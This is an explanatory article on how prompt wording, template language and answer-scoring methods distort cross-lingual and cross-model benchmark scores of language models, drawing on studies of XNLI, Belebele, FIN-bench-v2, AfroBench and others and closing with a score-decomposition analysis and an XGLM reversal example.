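# How prompt wording and template choice distort cross-lingual evaluation of large language models

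## What an evaluation prompt contains and how a score is read from it

A benchmark for language models is a set of test items with known answers and a procedure for giving them to a model and marking its answers. A language model takes text as input, so someone has to write each item as text, and the wording affects the score. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) ran the same models on the same questions in two common prompt styles and saw accuracy shift by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. Yet people compare scores across languages as if the wording had no effect, and take a lower score in Swahili than in English as a sign that the model is worse at Swahili.

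A template is the fixed text with slots for the test item, and a prompt is the complete text that goes to the model. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines a template as a function whose variables are filled in to produce a prompt. Most benchmarks fix one template per task. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found this practice in BIG-bench and HELM, two large benchmark collections, and noted that the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose their templates.

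### Building a prompt around one item

XNLI is a test of natural language inference. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral class). In one of its English items the premise is "You don't have to stay there." and the hypothesis is "You can leave." The correct class is entailment. A simple template for such items might look like this:

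```
Does sentence 1 imply sentence 2? Answer Yes, No or Maybe.
Sentence 1: {premise}
Sentence 2: {hypothesis}
Answer:
```

The first line is the instruction, and the curly brackets mark the slots. Yes, No and Maybe are the label words, which stand for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Each XNLI example contains only two sentences and a class, so the evaluator wrote everything else, including the line breaks and colons.

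A template does not have to contain an instruction. In *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) tested their multilingual model XGLM with a template that joins the premise, "right?", a label word and the hypothesis into one line. The label words were Yes for entailment, No for contradiction and Also for neutral. With Yes, the item becomes "You don't have to stay there, right? Yes, You can leave."

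The evaluator can also put solved examples, called demonstrations, in front of the item. A prompt without any is zero-shot and a prompt with some is few-shot. With one invented demonstration, the prompt becomes:

```
Does sentence 1 imply sentence 2? Answer Yes, No or Maybe.

Sentence 1: The shop closes at six.
Sentence 2: The shop is open all night.
Answer: No

Sentence 1: You don't have to stay there.
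Sentence 2: You can leave.
Answer:
```

Each demonstration brings further choices: which examples, how many, in what order and in what language.

Prompts for chat models also need special markers. Developers train these models on conversations in which the markers show where each message begins and ends, so the evaluation software has to wrap the prompt in the same ones. Often a system message, a short general text about how the model should behave, comes before the prompt. These additions are easy to overlook and can differ between models in the same study. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), a comparison of English and Norwegian, the researchers sent "You are a helpful assistant." to Claude and to three models hosted on Microsoft's Azure, but sent Gemini no explicit system message. Evaluators may also be unable to see some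 of the additions. Mizrahi and colleagues kept closed models out of their main experiments partly because the companies' interfaces reportedly alter incoming prompts in undisclosed ways.

### Two ways of reading an answer

An evaluator can determine a model's answer without having it generate text. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), so the evaluator can compare the probabilities of Yes, No and Maybe after the prompt and take the most probable as the answer. For candidates of several tokens, the evaluator adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage unless the evaluator corrects for length. The template of Lin and colleagues has the label word in the middle, so the evaluator compares the probabilities of three whole strings, and the result also depends on how probable the hypothesis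 is after each label word.

The alternative is to let the model generate a reply and then extract an answer from it, usually with a program that searches for a fixed pattern. If the program looks for Yes, No or Maybe, a reply of "Sí" to a Spanish item counts as wrong, and so does "It does follow". Comparing probabilities avoids this problem because it always selects one of the candidate answers. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code and the model's outputs, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects wrong answers or answers in the wrong format.

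Whether evaluators score a model from its probabilities or its generated text often depends on what they can access. Many companies' interfaces hide or heavily restrict the probabilities, so evaluators of closed models have to use generated text.

The two methods can disagree about whether a language gap exists. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained an English model and a Spanish model on the same content, with the English corpus translated for the Spanish one. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the English model led by 5.3 points when scored by answer probabilities. When the models generated their answers after five demonstrations, the scores were 33.1 and 33.2 percent. Those scores are low because a generated answer had to match the reference exactly, and marking this strict could also hide a real difference between the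 models. Still, a reader who saw only the probability-based result would have concluded that the Spanish model had learned less.

When a question comes with answer options, the evaluator also decides whether to show them. In cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model scores each full answer text as a continuation. In multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the model scores the letters. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) also test a hybrid format, in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the model scores the full answer texts.

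### Kinds of model, and the score that guessing would earn

A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further on many tasks phrased as prompts, so that it performs the task a prompt describes. For example, *BLOOM* (2022) reports that participants in a series of hackathons wrote more than 2,000 prompts for over 170 datasets. The project trained its base model, BLOOM, on an extended version of this collection to produce BLOOMZ.

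The difference is clearest in zero-shot tests. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that BLOOM performed close to random guessing on natural language inference, which they attributed to zero-shot testing with untuned prompts. BLOOMZ reached about 53 percent on XNLI with English templates. Its tuning data paired items in many languages with English prompts, which matters to anyone using BLOOMZ to compare English templates with translated ones.

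Evaluators call the score that guessing would earn the chance level. It depends on the number of options, which differs between the four test sets that come up most often in work on prompts and languages:

| Test set | What the model has to do | Languages | Options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Classify the relation between two sentences | 15 | 3 | 33.3% |
| XCOPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 11 | 2 | 50% |
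| Belebele | Answer a question about a short passage | 122 language variants | 4 | 25% |
| MMMLU | Answer an exam question from one of 57 subjects | 14 | 4 | 25% |

All four began in English. For XNLI, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (*XNLI*, 2018) collected 7,500 English items, hired translators for the other languages and copied the English class labels to the translations. OpenAI released MMMLU, a translation of the English test MMLU. Each item has a question, four lettered options and a letter as the answer (EvalScope, *MMMLU*).

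Raw scores from test sets with different chance levels are hard to compare. One remedy, among the options Qian and colleagues include, is to subtract the chance level from the score and divide by the difference between a perfect score and chance. XGLM's largest version scored 46.3 percent on XNLI and, with English templates, averaged 59.8 percent over four languages of XCOPA, both zero-shot. After rescaling, both scores are about 0.2.

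A model can score at chance even when it has the ability being tested. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an English base model from 2022, on ARC-Easy. It scored 72.4 percent in cloze format and 26.5 percent in lettered multiple-choice format, where guessing would score about 25 percent. Its output showed that it had failed to follow the lettered format. Small recent models have similar trouble. In zero-shot multiple-choice tests, Janeiro and colleagues' models missed several questions that they had answered correctly in generated text. Qian and colleagues report that larger models handle lettered answers better, and they recommend cloze format mainly for small models.

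### Four ways to prompt in a second language

If the inference item is in Chinese, the evaluator can keep the English template, translate it by machine, have a person translate it, or ask a Chinese speaker to write a new one. The table shows the item in each of the four templates, with the label word for entailment filled in.

| Template | Filled prompt | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 你不必待在那里, right? Yes, 你可以离开。 | You don't have to stay there, right? Yes, you can leave. |
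| Machine-translated | 你不必待在那里, 对吗? 是的,你可以离开。 | You don't have to stay there, correct? Yes, you can leave. |
| Human-translated | 你不必待在那里,是吧?对,你可以离开。 | You don't have to stay there, right? Right, you can leave. |
| Native-written | 你不必待在那里 由此可知,你可以离开。 | You don't have to stay there; from this one can tell that you can leave. |

The template wording in the English, machine-translated and native-written rows comes from Lin and colleagues. The human-translated row and the Chinese test sentences are illustrative examples.

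Keeping the English template takes no extra work and gives every language the same instruction, but the prompt then switches language in the middle. Janeiro and colleagues observe that standard benchmarks often leave "Question:" and "Answer:" in English around items in other languages. They found that this mismatch lowers the probability the model assigns to the first words of the answer. They tested models trained on a single language, for which an English heading is far more unusual than it would be for a multilingual model.

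Machine translation can damage a prompt's content. *A Fair Comparison without Translationese* (Enomoto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an English instruction that lost its numerical information when translated into Japanese. A human translator would probably catch that error, but even a faithful translation follows the English construction, as with "right?" in the third row of the table.

The native-written template drops that construction. Lin and colleagues asked only that native speakers write a natural fill-in-the-gap question, and the Chinese author wrote a statement of inference. This makes the template more idiomatic but also changes its meaning. If its scores differ from the English template's, the cause could be the language or the new content.

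Enomoto and colleagues tried to separate the two. They listed what each instruction had to contain, had GPT-4 write the instruction independently in every language, checked that the versions matched, and gave them to native speakers to polish. They had considered having native speakers write directly from the list, but the results varied too much in content and style. They also varied the language of the label words separately, running the same review-classification task once with the English labels "good" and "bad" and once with labels in the language of the reviews.

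Published descriptions do not always distinguish these kinds of template. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) lists "native prompts" for 101 languages, but 87 of them are direct translations of one English sentence and are therefore translated templates. Translation can change the meaning of even a very short template. *BenchMAX* (2025) uses a two-line template for mathematics in 17 languages. The heading above the exercise means "question" in English, Spanish, French and German, but "problem" in Russian. "Problem" is the ordinary Russian word for a mathematical exercise and arguably the better choice, but it makes the Russian prompt slightly different.

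### What the scores are used to compare

People draw several kinds of comparison from such scores, and a template can upset each of them in its own way.

The simplest comparison is between several models in one language, to find which is best. All the models get the same template, which may suit some of them better than others. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two defensible evaluation setups and got largely opposite orders, with a Kendall's tau of -0.6 on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for reversed ones. The setups differed in five respects, including cloze versus multiple-choice format, so the reversal cannot be attributed to format alone.

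Another comparison tests a single model in several languages to find where it is weaker. The template may then change along with the language. In the 2021 experiments with XGLM, the model scored about 2 points higher in English than in Chinese on a sample of XNLI when both used the English template, and about 17 points higher when each used its own native-written template. By contrast, *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) reports that, across three models and three benchmarks, accuracy varied more between languages with English system messages than with system messages in the language of the question, although the difference in average accuracy was marginal.

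The most demanding comparison concerns the size of the language gap: whether model A loses less than model B in going from English to Norwegian, say. It takes four scores, and the result is the difference between two differences:

(A in English − A in Norwegian) − (B in English − B in Norwegian)

Anything in the prompt that affects one of the four scores more than the others also affects the comparison between them. For example, in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, the English and Norwegian study mentioned earlier, the researchers sent the question alone when they wanted an answer in the same language. When they wanted an answer in the other language, they put a request for it before the question, written in the question's language. The paper acknowledges that its cross-lingual results therefore mix the effects of the question's language,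 the presence of a request and the request's language.

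## How much a change of template moves scores

Researchers summarize template effects in different ways, so their figures can't be compared directly. Suppose a model scores 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68 percent on the same items with five templates. The template spread (the best score minus the worst) is 8 points, the best score is 4 points above the average, and the standard deviation is about 3 points. The spread also depends on how many templates the evaluator tries, because adding a template can never narrow it.

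### Layout and wording in English

Formatting alone can change a score substantially. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept each template's wording and changed only its punctuation, capitalization, spacing and numbering style, such as "Passage:" to "PASSAGE:" or (A) to [A]. They tested 10 randomly chosen formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using the same demonstrations in every format. The median template spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every test of LLaMA-2. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

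A search of 320 formats per task for GPT-3.5 found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Since 320 formats give far more chances of an extreme score than 10 do, GPT-3.5 was probably the steadier model, although the search did not run every format on every item.

Changing the format can also reverse a comparison between two models. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. When one model led by at least 2 points in one format, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points about 14 percent of the time. In 76 percent of these reversals both results were statistically significant, so an evaluator who used only one format would have found a significant lead that the other format reversed.

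Mizrahi and colleagues studied wording rather than layout. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, which left about 200 per task. For another 14 tasks they used human-written paraphrases. They tested 20 models in all and measured how closely the templates agreed on the models' ranking, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench.

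On one BIG-bench task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28 percent on average but raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46 percent. An evaluator could not have predicted these effects from the meaning of the words, or corrected for them by choosing the clearer word.

Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of templates with a negative Kendall's tau, meaning that more pairs of models changed order than kept it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a task with about 200 templates has nearly 20,000 pairs of templates, and the most extreme pair is a poor guide to the typical one. The researchers also ran each template on only 100 items. At that sample size, an accuracy of 50 percent has a standard error of 5 points, so chance alone would reorder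 models of similar ability. Kendall's W is a better summary because it uses all the templates at once.

### Finnish, German, African languages and Slovak

*FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025) measures template effects in Finnish, using handwritten templates, usually five in cloze format and five in multiple-choice format for each task. It tested four instruction-tuned models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout and two models from the Finnish-oriented Poro family. On many tasks, the five templates in a given format produced similar scores. On Belebele in multiple-choice format, however, the average score of the four models ranged from about 37 percent with the worst template to about 57 percent with the best.

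The 20-point difference is large given that chance on Belebele is 25 percent. The models averaged 32 points above chance with the best template and only 12 with the worst. Because 20 points is an average, at least one model's score must have differed by that much, and some may have differed by more.

In German, template effects look small or large depending on the measure. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 39 models for the public sector and tested 15 of them for template effects. The models summarized 850 European Union legal documents with three prompts: a bare instruction, the benchmark's regular prompt with a role and some context, and a detailed prompt asking for four specific sections. The overall score averaged two measures of similarity to a reference summary and a factual correctness score from a judge model.

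The three prompts differ in content as well as wording. The detailed one follows the structure of the reference summaries, which gives the model useful information that the bare one omits. (The paper gives the bare instruction as "Translate the following text", presumably a slip, since the models scored almost as well with it as with the others.) Equally informative prompts might have produced smaller effects.

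For the median model, the overall score varied by 3.4 points over the three prompts. The best and worst models were 24.2 points apart, so the prompt effect was about 14 percent of the spread between models. The rankings still changed a good deal. Kendall's tau between two prompts averaged 0.615 on the individual measures and 0.683 on the overall score. With 15 models, a tau of 0.615 means that about 20 of the 105 pairs change order. On one of the similarity measures, a model moved 10 places.

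Most of the rank changes were in the middle of the table, where a change of 1 or 2 points could move a model past several others. The strongest and weakest groups stayed separate with every prompt. A single prompt was therefore enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank models with similar scores.

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) covers 64 African languages, and its current version includes models from 2024. It uses five templates for most tasks and three for tasks that require longer text, such as translation and summarization. It reports how far the best template lies above the average, rather than the spread across templates. On the text-generation tasks this gap was under 6 points for every model, and smallest for translation. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the smallest gaps overall and Gemma 2 9B the largest. GPT-4o's scores varied strongly on a few tasks, including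 hate speech detection, cross-lingual question answering and mathematics.

Ojo and colleagues conclude that models are not sensitive to the template when they generate text. But the metrics for these tasks measure similarity to a reference text, and a point on such a scale is not equivalent to a point of accuracy. On summarization, six of the 12 models score between 66.1 and 67.6 with their best templates, so a template effect of 2 points could reorder all six if it differed between models.

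An average can also be small because large effects cancel out. *The Brittle Compass* (Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues, 2026) compares English and Slovak prompts on three tasks about migration in Slovak news. The paper first appeared at a 2025 workshop and tests models from that period. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

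The models scored 2.1 points higher on average with English prompts than with Slovak ones when judging how relevant an article was to migration. They scored higher with Slovak prompts when judging whether a sentence concerned Slovakia (by 0.5 points) and when extracting places of origin and destination (by 1.7 points). Only the 1.7-point difference was statistically significant.

Individual models' scores moved much further. On the article task, the zero-shot score of DeepSeek's chat model fell from 53.6 to 29.4 when the prompt changed from English to Slovak, while Llama 3.3 70B, with a prompting method that adds retrieved text, rose from 47.1 to 61.3. Some of this may be noise, because Harvan and colleagues ran each test only once. Ten of the 48 scores on the article task, from three different models, are exactly 47.09, which suggests that a few test items decided much of the result. The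 study is therefore stronger evidence that averages can hide differences between models than that a particular model does better with prompts in a particular language.

### Which models are most sensitive

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for a current closed model, GPT-6 Luna. The researchers had several systems classify 12,633 social-media texts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian as joy, sadness, anger or fear. GPT-6 Luna and the small open Qwen models generated their answers as text. The others were decision models, which instead assign a probability to every option in a fixed list.

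The main experiment used four Italian prompts, which differed in wording and in the order of the emotions. The researchers then repeated the test on the German, Spanish and French texts with instructions in the language of each text. The table gives the results in points of macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the four emotions.

| System | Type | Standard deviation over four prompts | Change with instructions in the text's language |
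|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| OpenAI Decisions | Decision model | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | General language model | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Strands Decider 2B | Decision model | 1.2 | About 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General language model | About 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | General language model | 7.3 | +6.2 |

The scores of the three leading systems, Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna, hardly changed with the language of the instructions. OpenAI Decisions runs on GPT-6 Luna, so the results for those two are not independent. Because GPT-6 Luna can give different answers to identical input, Piccolo and colleagues also ran it a second time with the same prompts. Changing the prompt accounted for a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and repeating the run accounted for 0.9. A small difference between two prompts for GPT-6 Luna on this task may therefore be due only to variation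 between runs.

Qwen3.5-2B was unstable. On one Italian test set of 163 texts, its best and worst prompts were 31 points apart. Qwen3.5-4B, from the same family, had about a third of the smaller model's standard deviation. Size doesn't explain everything, though, because Strands Decider 2B was stable despite having the same number of parameters as Qwen3.5-2B and starting from the same base model. The difference between these two must come from how their developers trained them after that point.

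Other studies also find that scores vary less for larger models. In AfroBench, Gemma 2 27B varied less than Gemma 2 9B. Harvan and colleagues removed the task description from a longer prompt, which is a harsher change than rewording it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lost about 1.4 percent of their scores, while GPT-4.1 nano lost 10 percent and GPT-4o mini lost 24 percent. The larger models could evidently infer the task from the rest of the prompt.

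The broadest comparison covers 50 open models, but it measures changes inside the model rather than changes in scores. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, started from the log-odds that a model assigns to the correct answer:

v = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the correct answer. The researchers broke v down into a sum of contributions from combinations of words in the question and its options. For example, "green" and "hand" make a joint contribution when they appear together as an idiom for a beginner. The researchers then made a small change to the template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and measured how much the contributions changed.

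The contributions changed less in larger models than in smaller ones, and less in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Demonstrations also reduced the changes. Models that use all their parameters for every token were generally steadier than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. Even when the final answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the important contributions changed sign or changed greatly in size. An answer that stays the same under one change of template may therefore still change under another, although Qin and colleagues' measure does not show how often such changes would affect a benchmark score.

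Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that model size, instruction tuning and demonstrations did not eliminate sensitivity, which fits with later results in which these factors only reduce it. Comparing a small model with a large one on a single template is therefore risky, because the small model's score depends more on the choice of template. A strong model can still be sensitive on particular tasks, as in GPT-4o's AfroBench results.

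### How much of the effect comes from marking

A model may answer correctly with every template and still lose marks with some of them because of how it words its reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the sensitivity to templates reported in earlier work. They tested seven models on six English benchmarks, with 12 templates each, and marked the answers in two ways.

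On multiple-choice tests, the conventional scoring method compared the probabilities of the answer options. In the alternative method, the model wrote a reply and a judge model decided whether it matched the correct answer. With conventional scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on the science test ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge model, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

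The low end of the conventional range is close to chance, as it was for GPT-NeoX-20B in the lettered format described earlier. This can happen when a template leads the model to begin its reply with a phrase such as "The answer is", because the probabilities of the letters at the very start of the reply then indicate little about which option the model would go on to name. The same model scores far higher with a template that brings the letter to the start of the reply.

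Rankings also became more consistent. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings that two templates produce, where 1 means identical rankings. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions with all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional marking | Rank correlation, judge model | Questions marked the same with all 12 templates |
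|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

For the three multiple-choice tests, both correlations cover the same four open models, while the MATH figures cover all seven models. On MATH, the conventional method was a program that recognized mathematically equivalent answers, and its results were as stable as those from a judge model. Evaluators therefore don't need a judge model, which introduces its own errors, to get stable results on MATH.

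Hua and colleagues' argument probably applies to part of the older evidence. With many templates, Kendall's W is nearly equal to the average Spearman correlation, so the figure of 0.30 for ARC-Challenge falls within the range that Mizrahi and colleagues found on their simple word tasks. Their rankings agreed better on the harder BIG-bench tasks, where they had added an example of the expected answer format to every prompt. The tasks and the set of models also differed, but one would expect this pattern if badly formatted answers caused some of the disagreement. The 20-point range on Finnish Belebele also comes from comparing answer probabilities, and Kytöniemi and colleagues did not repeat that test with generated answers, so some of those 20 points may reflect the scoring more than the models' reading of Finnish.

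On the multiple-choice tests, however, Hua and colleagues changed two things at once: the model wrote a reply instead of choosing an answer by probability, and a judge model marked the reply. Their results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

Individual answers can also change with the template even when the average score barely moves. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the template changed whether Gemma 2 9B answered correctly on 48 percent of the questions. The gains and losses nearly canceled out in the overall score. Template choice is therefore less of a concern for someone who needs only the average over a large test than for someone who reports results for a small test set or for individual questions.

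Rigid marking cannot explain the results for Qwen3.5-2B either. In Piccolo and colleagues' main experiment, only 6 of its roughly 50,000 answers failed to name exactly one emotion, so the marking program had very few unclear answers to misread. The instability also remained when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four emotions instead of having the model generate an answer. The model chose whichever emotion came first in the list 10.6 percentage points more often than it should have. Each prompt changed both the order and the wording, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the change in the model's choices.

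The German results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Dalerci and colleagues used similarity measures and a judge model rather than exact matching, and the models' rankings still changed. However, their prompts contained different information.

Paraphrasing a clear instruction usually has little effect on a capable model's average score when answers are marked carefully. The extreme spreads in earlier studies are a poor guide to such models, but they remain relevant to small models and to any benchmark, such as FIN-bench-v2, that still uses the conventional methods.

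### Scores near chance

A small spread in scores across templates shows robustness only if the scores could have varied more. In an invented two-option test, a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest. A good template lets the model use its knowledge, while a poor one divides the odds that it will do so by three in every language. The table shows the results for three languages in which the model starts with different levels of knowledge.

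| Share of answers known | Score with good template | Score with poor template | Template spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.0% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 10% | 55.0% | 51.8% | 3.2 points |

The poor template has the same effect on the odds in every row, but the model looks most robust in the language it knows least. Subtracting the chance level does not solve the problem, because the share of answers the model gets from knowledge still falls by 15 points in the top row, 25 in the middle and only about 6 at the bottom.

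AfroBench contains many scores of this kind. With its best template, LLaMA 2 7B got 2.0 percent of the mathematics problems right, so its average over all templates cannot have been more than 2 points lower. On the benchmark's four-option exam questions, the same model's best score was 25.6 percent, almost exactly the 25 percent expected from guessing. Neither result could provide much evidence that the model is robust to changes of template.

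A score near chance can also mean that every template in a set has failed. GoldenSwag tests whether a model can pick the best continuation of a text. In FIN-bench-v2, all four models scored above 60 percent on the Finnish version in cloze format but close to chance in multiple-choice format. With one demonstration, three of the four did at least as well in multiple-choice as in cloze format, so they clearly had the ability being tested. Someone who saw only the zero-shot multiple-choice results might have taken similar low scores from all five templates as reliable proof that the models lacked it.

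The same problem occurs at the top of the scale. All four models scored above 92 percent in both formats on the sentiment classification test ScandiSent. Scores that high leave little room for variation, so the test cannot distinguish a model that is robust to format changes from one for which the task is easy.

Chance is a floor for scores only if the evaluator forces the model to choose an option. When the model generates its answers, unreadable replies count as wrong, so the score can fall to zero. A guessing model may then have a large template spread just because some templates produce more readable guesses.

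### Are low-resource languages more sensitive?

Templates plausibly matter more in languages for which models have had little training text. Harvan and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, write that prompt formatting becomes more critical in such languages. Testing this would require the same items in several languages, equivalent templates, the same models, and scores well away from both chance and the maximum. None of the studies described here meets all these conditions.

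FIN-bench-v2 reports a wide range of scores on one Finnish test but has no matching English experiment. AfroBench gives its gaps by model and task, without English figures for comparison. The Slovak study changes the language of the prompt but not of the texts, so it cannot show whether Slovak texts are more sensitive than English ones. Piccolo and colleagues used five widely spoken European languages, none of them low-resource.

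Changing the template can move scores a lot even in high-resource languages. Gemma 2 9B scored between 25 and 90 percent on an English test under conventional marking, and Qwen3.5-2B was unstable with texts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. In both cases the cause was the scoring method or the model, not a shortage of training text in the language.

That does not refute the claim, since the effect could be larger still in Wolof or Luganda. But the floor effect makes a simple comparison of spreads unreliable. If a model answers nearly every question correctly in English, about half in Finnish and only at chance level in Wolof, a template change that disturbs it equally in all three languages will produce the largest spread in Finnish. An evaluator could then conclude that languages with a moderate amount of training text are unusually sensitive and that the poorest-resourced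 ones are robust, when the only difference is the model's underlying ability in each language.

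## How a template effect becomes a false difference between languages or models

A template distorts a comparison when it lowers the score of one language or model more than another's. If it lowered every score by 5 points, the differences between scores would stay the same. By writing a score as a sum of separate effects, we can identify which effects distort which comparisons.

### A score as a sum

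For one model, one language and one template, let

```
score = μ + M + L + T + ML + MT + LT + MLT + e
```

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average over all the models, languages and templates in the study |
| M | How much better or worse the model is in general |
| L | How much easier or harder the items in this language are for all models |
| T | How much the template raises or lowers all scores |
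| ML | The model's particular strength or weakness in this language |
| MT | How well the template suits this model |
| LT | How well the template suits this language (the template-by-language interaction) |
| MLT | How well the template suits this model in this language, beyond what the other terms explain |
| e | Sampling error, which comes from the choice of test items |

The three-way term, MLT, could arise from differences in training. BLOOMZ's training paired items in many languages with English prompts, so an English template around a Swahili item may suit BLOOMZ better than it suits a model without that training, even if both models respond alike when the item is in English.

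Two recent statistical models of this kind each leave out one of the three factors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes prompts, items and models but not languages. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) includes models, benchmarks and languages but not templates.

Messing's version shows why a bigger test set doesn't solve the problem. In the formula for the uncertainty of an average score, sampling error shrinks as the number of items grows, but the general effect of the prompt shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. Running a million items through one template therefore gives a very precise score for that template only.

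### What cancels and what remains

Suppose model A answers English and Norwegian items with the same template t. Subtracting one score from the other removes everything they share, namely μ, M, T and MT:

```
English score − Norwegian score
  =  [L(en) − L(no)]  +  [ML(A,en) − ML(A,no)]
  +  [LT(en,t) − LT(no,t)]  +  [MLT(A,en,t) − MLT(A,no,t)]
  +  error
```

The first line on the right is the language difference the evaluator wants to measure. The second line comes from the template. A template distorts the comparison if it fits English sentences better than Norwegian ones, but not if it is equally poor for every model and language, or if it suits model A equally badly in every language.

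If models A and B both answer Norwegian items with template t, the terms L, T and LT cancel instead. The difference between their scores contains the difference in ability, plus MT and MLT. The template's poor fit with Norwegian no longer matters, because it lowers both models' scores by the same amount. But a template that happens to suit A now gives A a false lead.

When the evaluator compares the two models' language gaps, both kinds of cancellation apply, and MLT is the only template term that remains. Of the three comparisons, this one is therefore the best protected against template effects, but it has the most sampling error because it combines four scores.

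These results assume one template throughout. If English items get an English template and Norwegian items get a Norwegian one, T has a different value for each language and no longer cancels between them.

| Comparison | Template terms left with one shared template | Template terms left with one template per language |
|---|---|---|
| Two languages, one model | LT, MLT | T, MT, LT, MLT |
| Two models, one language | MT, MLT | MT, MLT |
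| Two models' language gaps | MLT | MT, MLT |

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, draws a related distinction between relative and absolute error. Relative error includes only effects that can change the order of the things compared, while absolute error also includes shifts common to all of them. When the languages share a template, T contributes only to absolute error. It makes a statement such as "the model scores 60 percent in Norwegian" unreliable but doesn't change the order of the languages.

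If a study's analysis has no term for the template, it attributes the template's effects to other terms. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. After accounting for the general effects of models, benchmarks and languages, they found that particular pairs of model and language still deviated by about 5 points. They are almost certain that these deviations come from undisclosed choices of training data. That may be right, but a design that does not vary the template cannot separate the model-language interaction (ML) from the model-language-template interaction (MLT). Quirks of individual templates would partly average out over the benchmarks, but a consistent tendency, such as one model's trouble with English headings around Hindi text, would remain and be indistinguishable from a weakness in Hindi.

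### A reversal in the XGLM results

Lin and colleagues ran the largest XGLM model, with 7.5 billion parameters, on the first 400 XNLI items in four languages. They tested every language with every native-written template, so some of the terms can be estimated from their results. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Template | English items | Chinese items | Spanish items | Hindi items | Chinese minus Spanish |
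|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.8 | 48.5 | 37.5 | 44.0 | +11.0 |
| Chinese | 33.5 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 36.0 | −1.0 |
| Spanish | 39.2 | 44.8 | 46.2 | 41.5 | −1.4 |
| Hindi | 45.0 | 39.5 | 34.2 | 36.2 | +5.3 |
| Each language's own | 50.8 | 33.5 | 46.2 | 36.2 | −12.7 |

With the English template and no demonstrations, XGLM scores 11 points higher in Chinese than in Spanish. With each language's own template, the same model on the same test items scores almost 13 points lower in Chinese than in Spanish, and its Chinese score is at chance.

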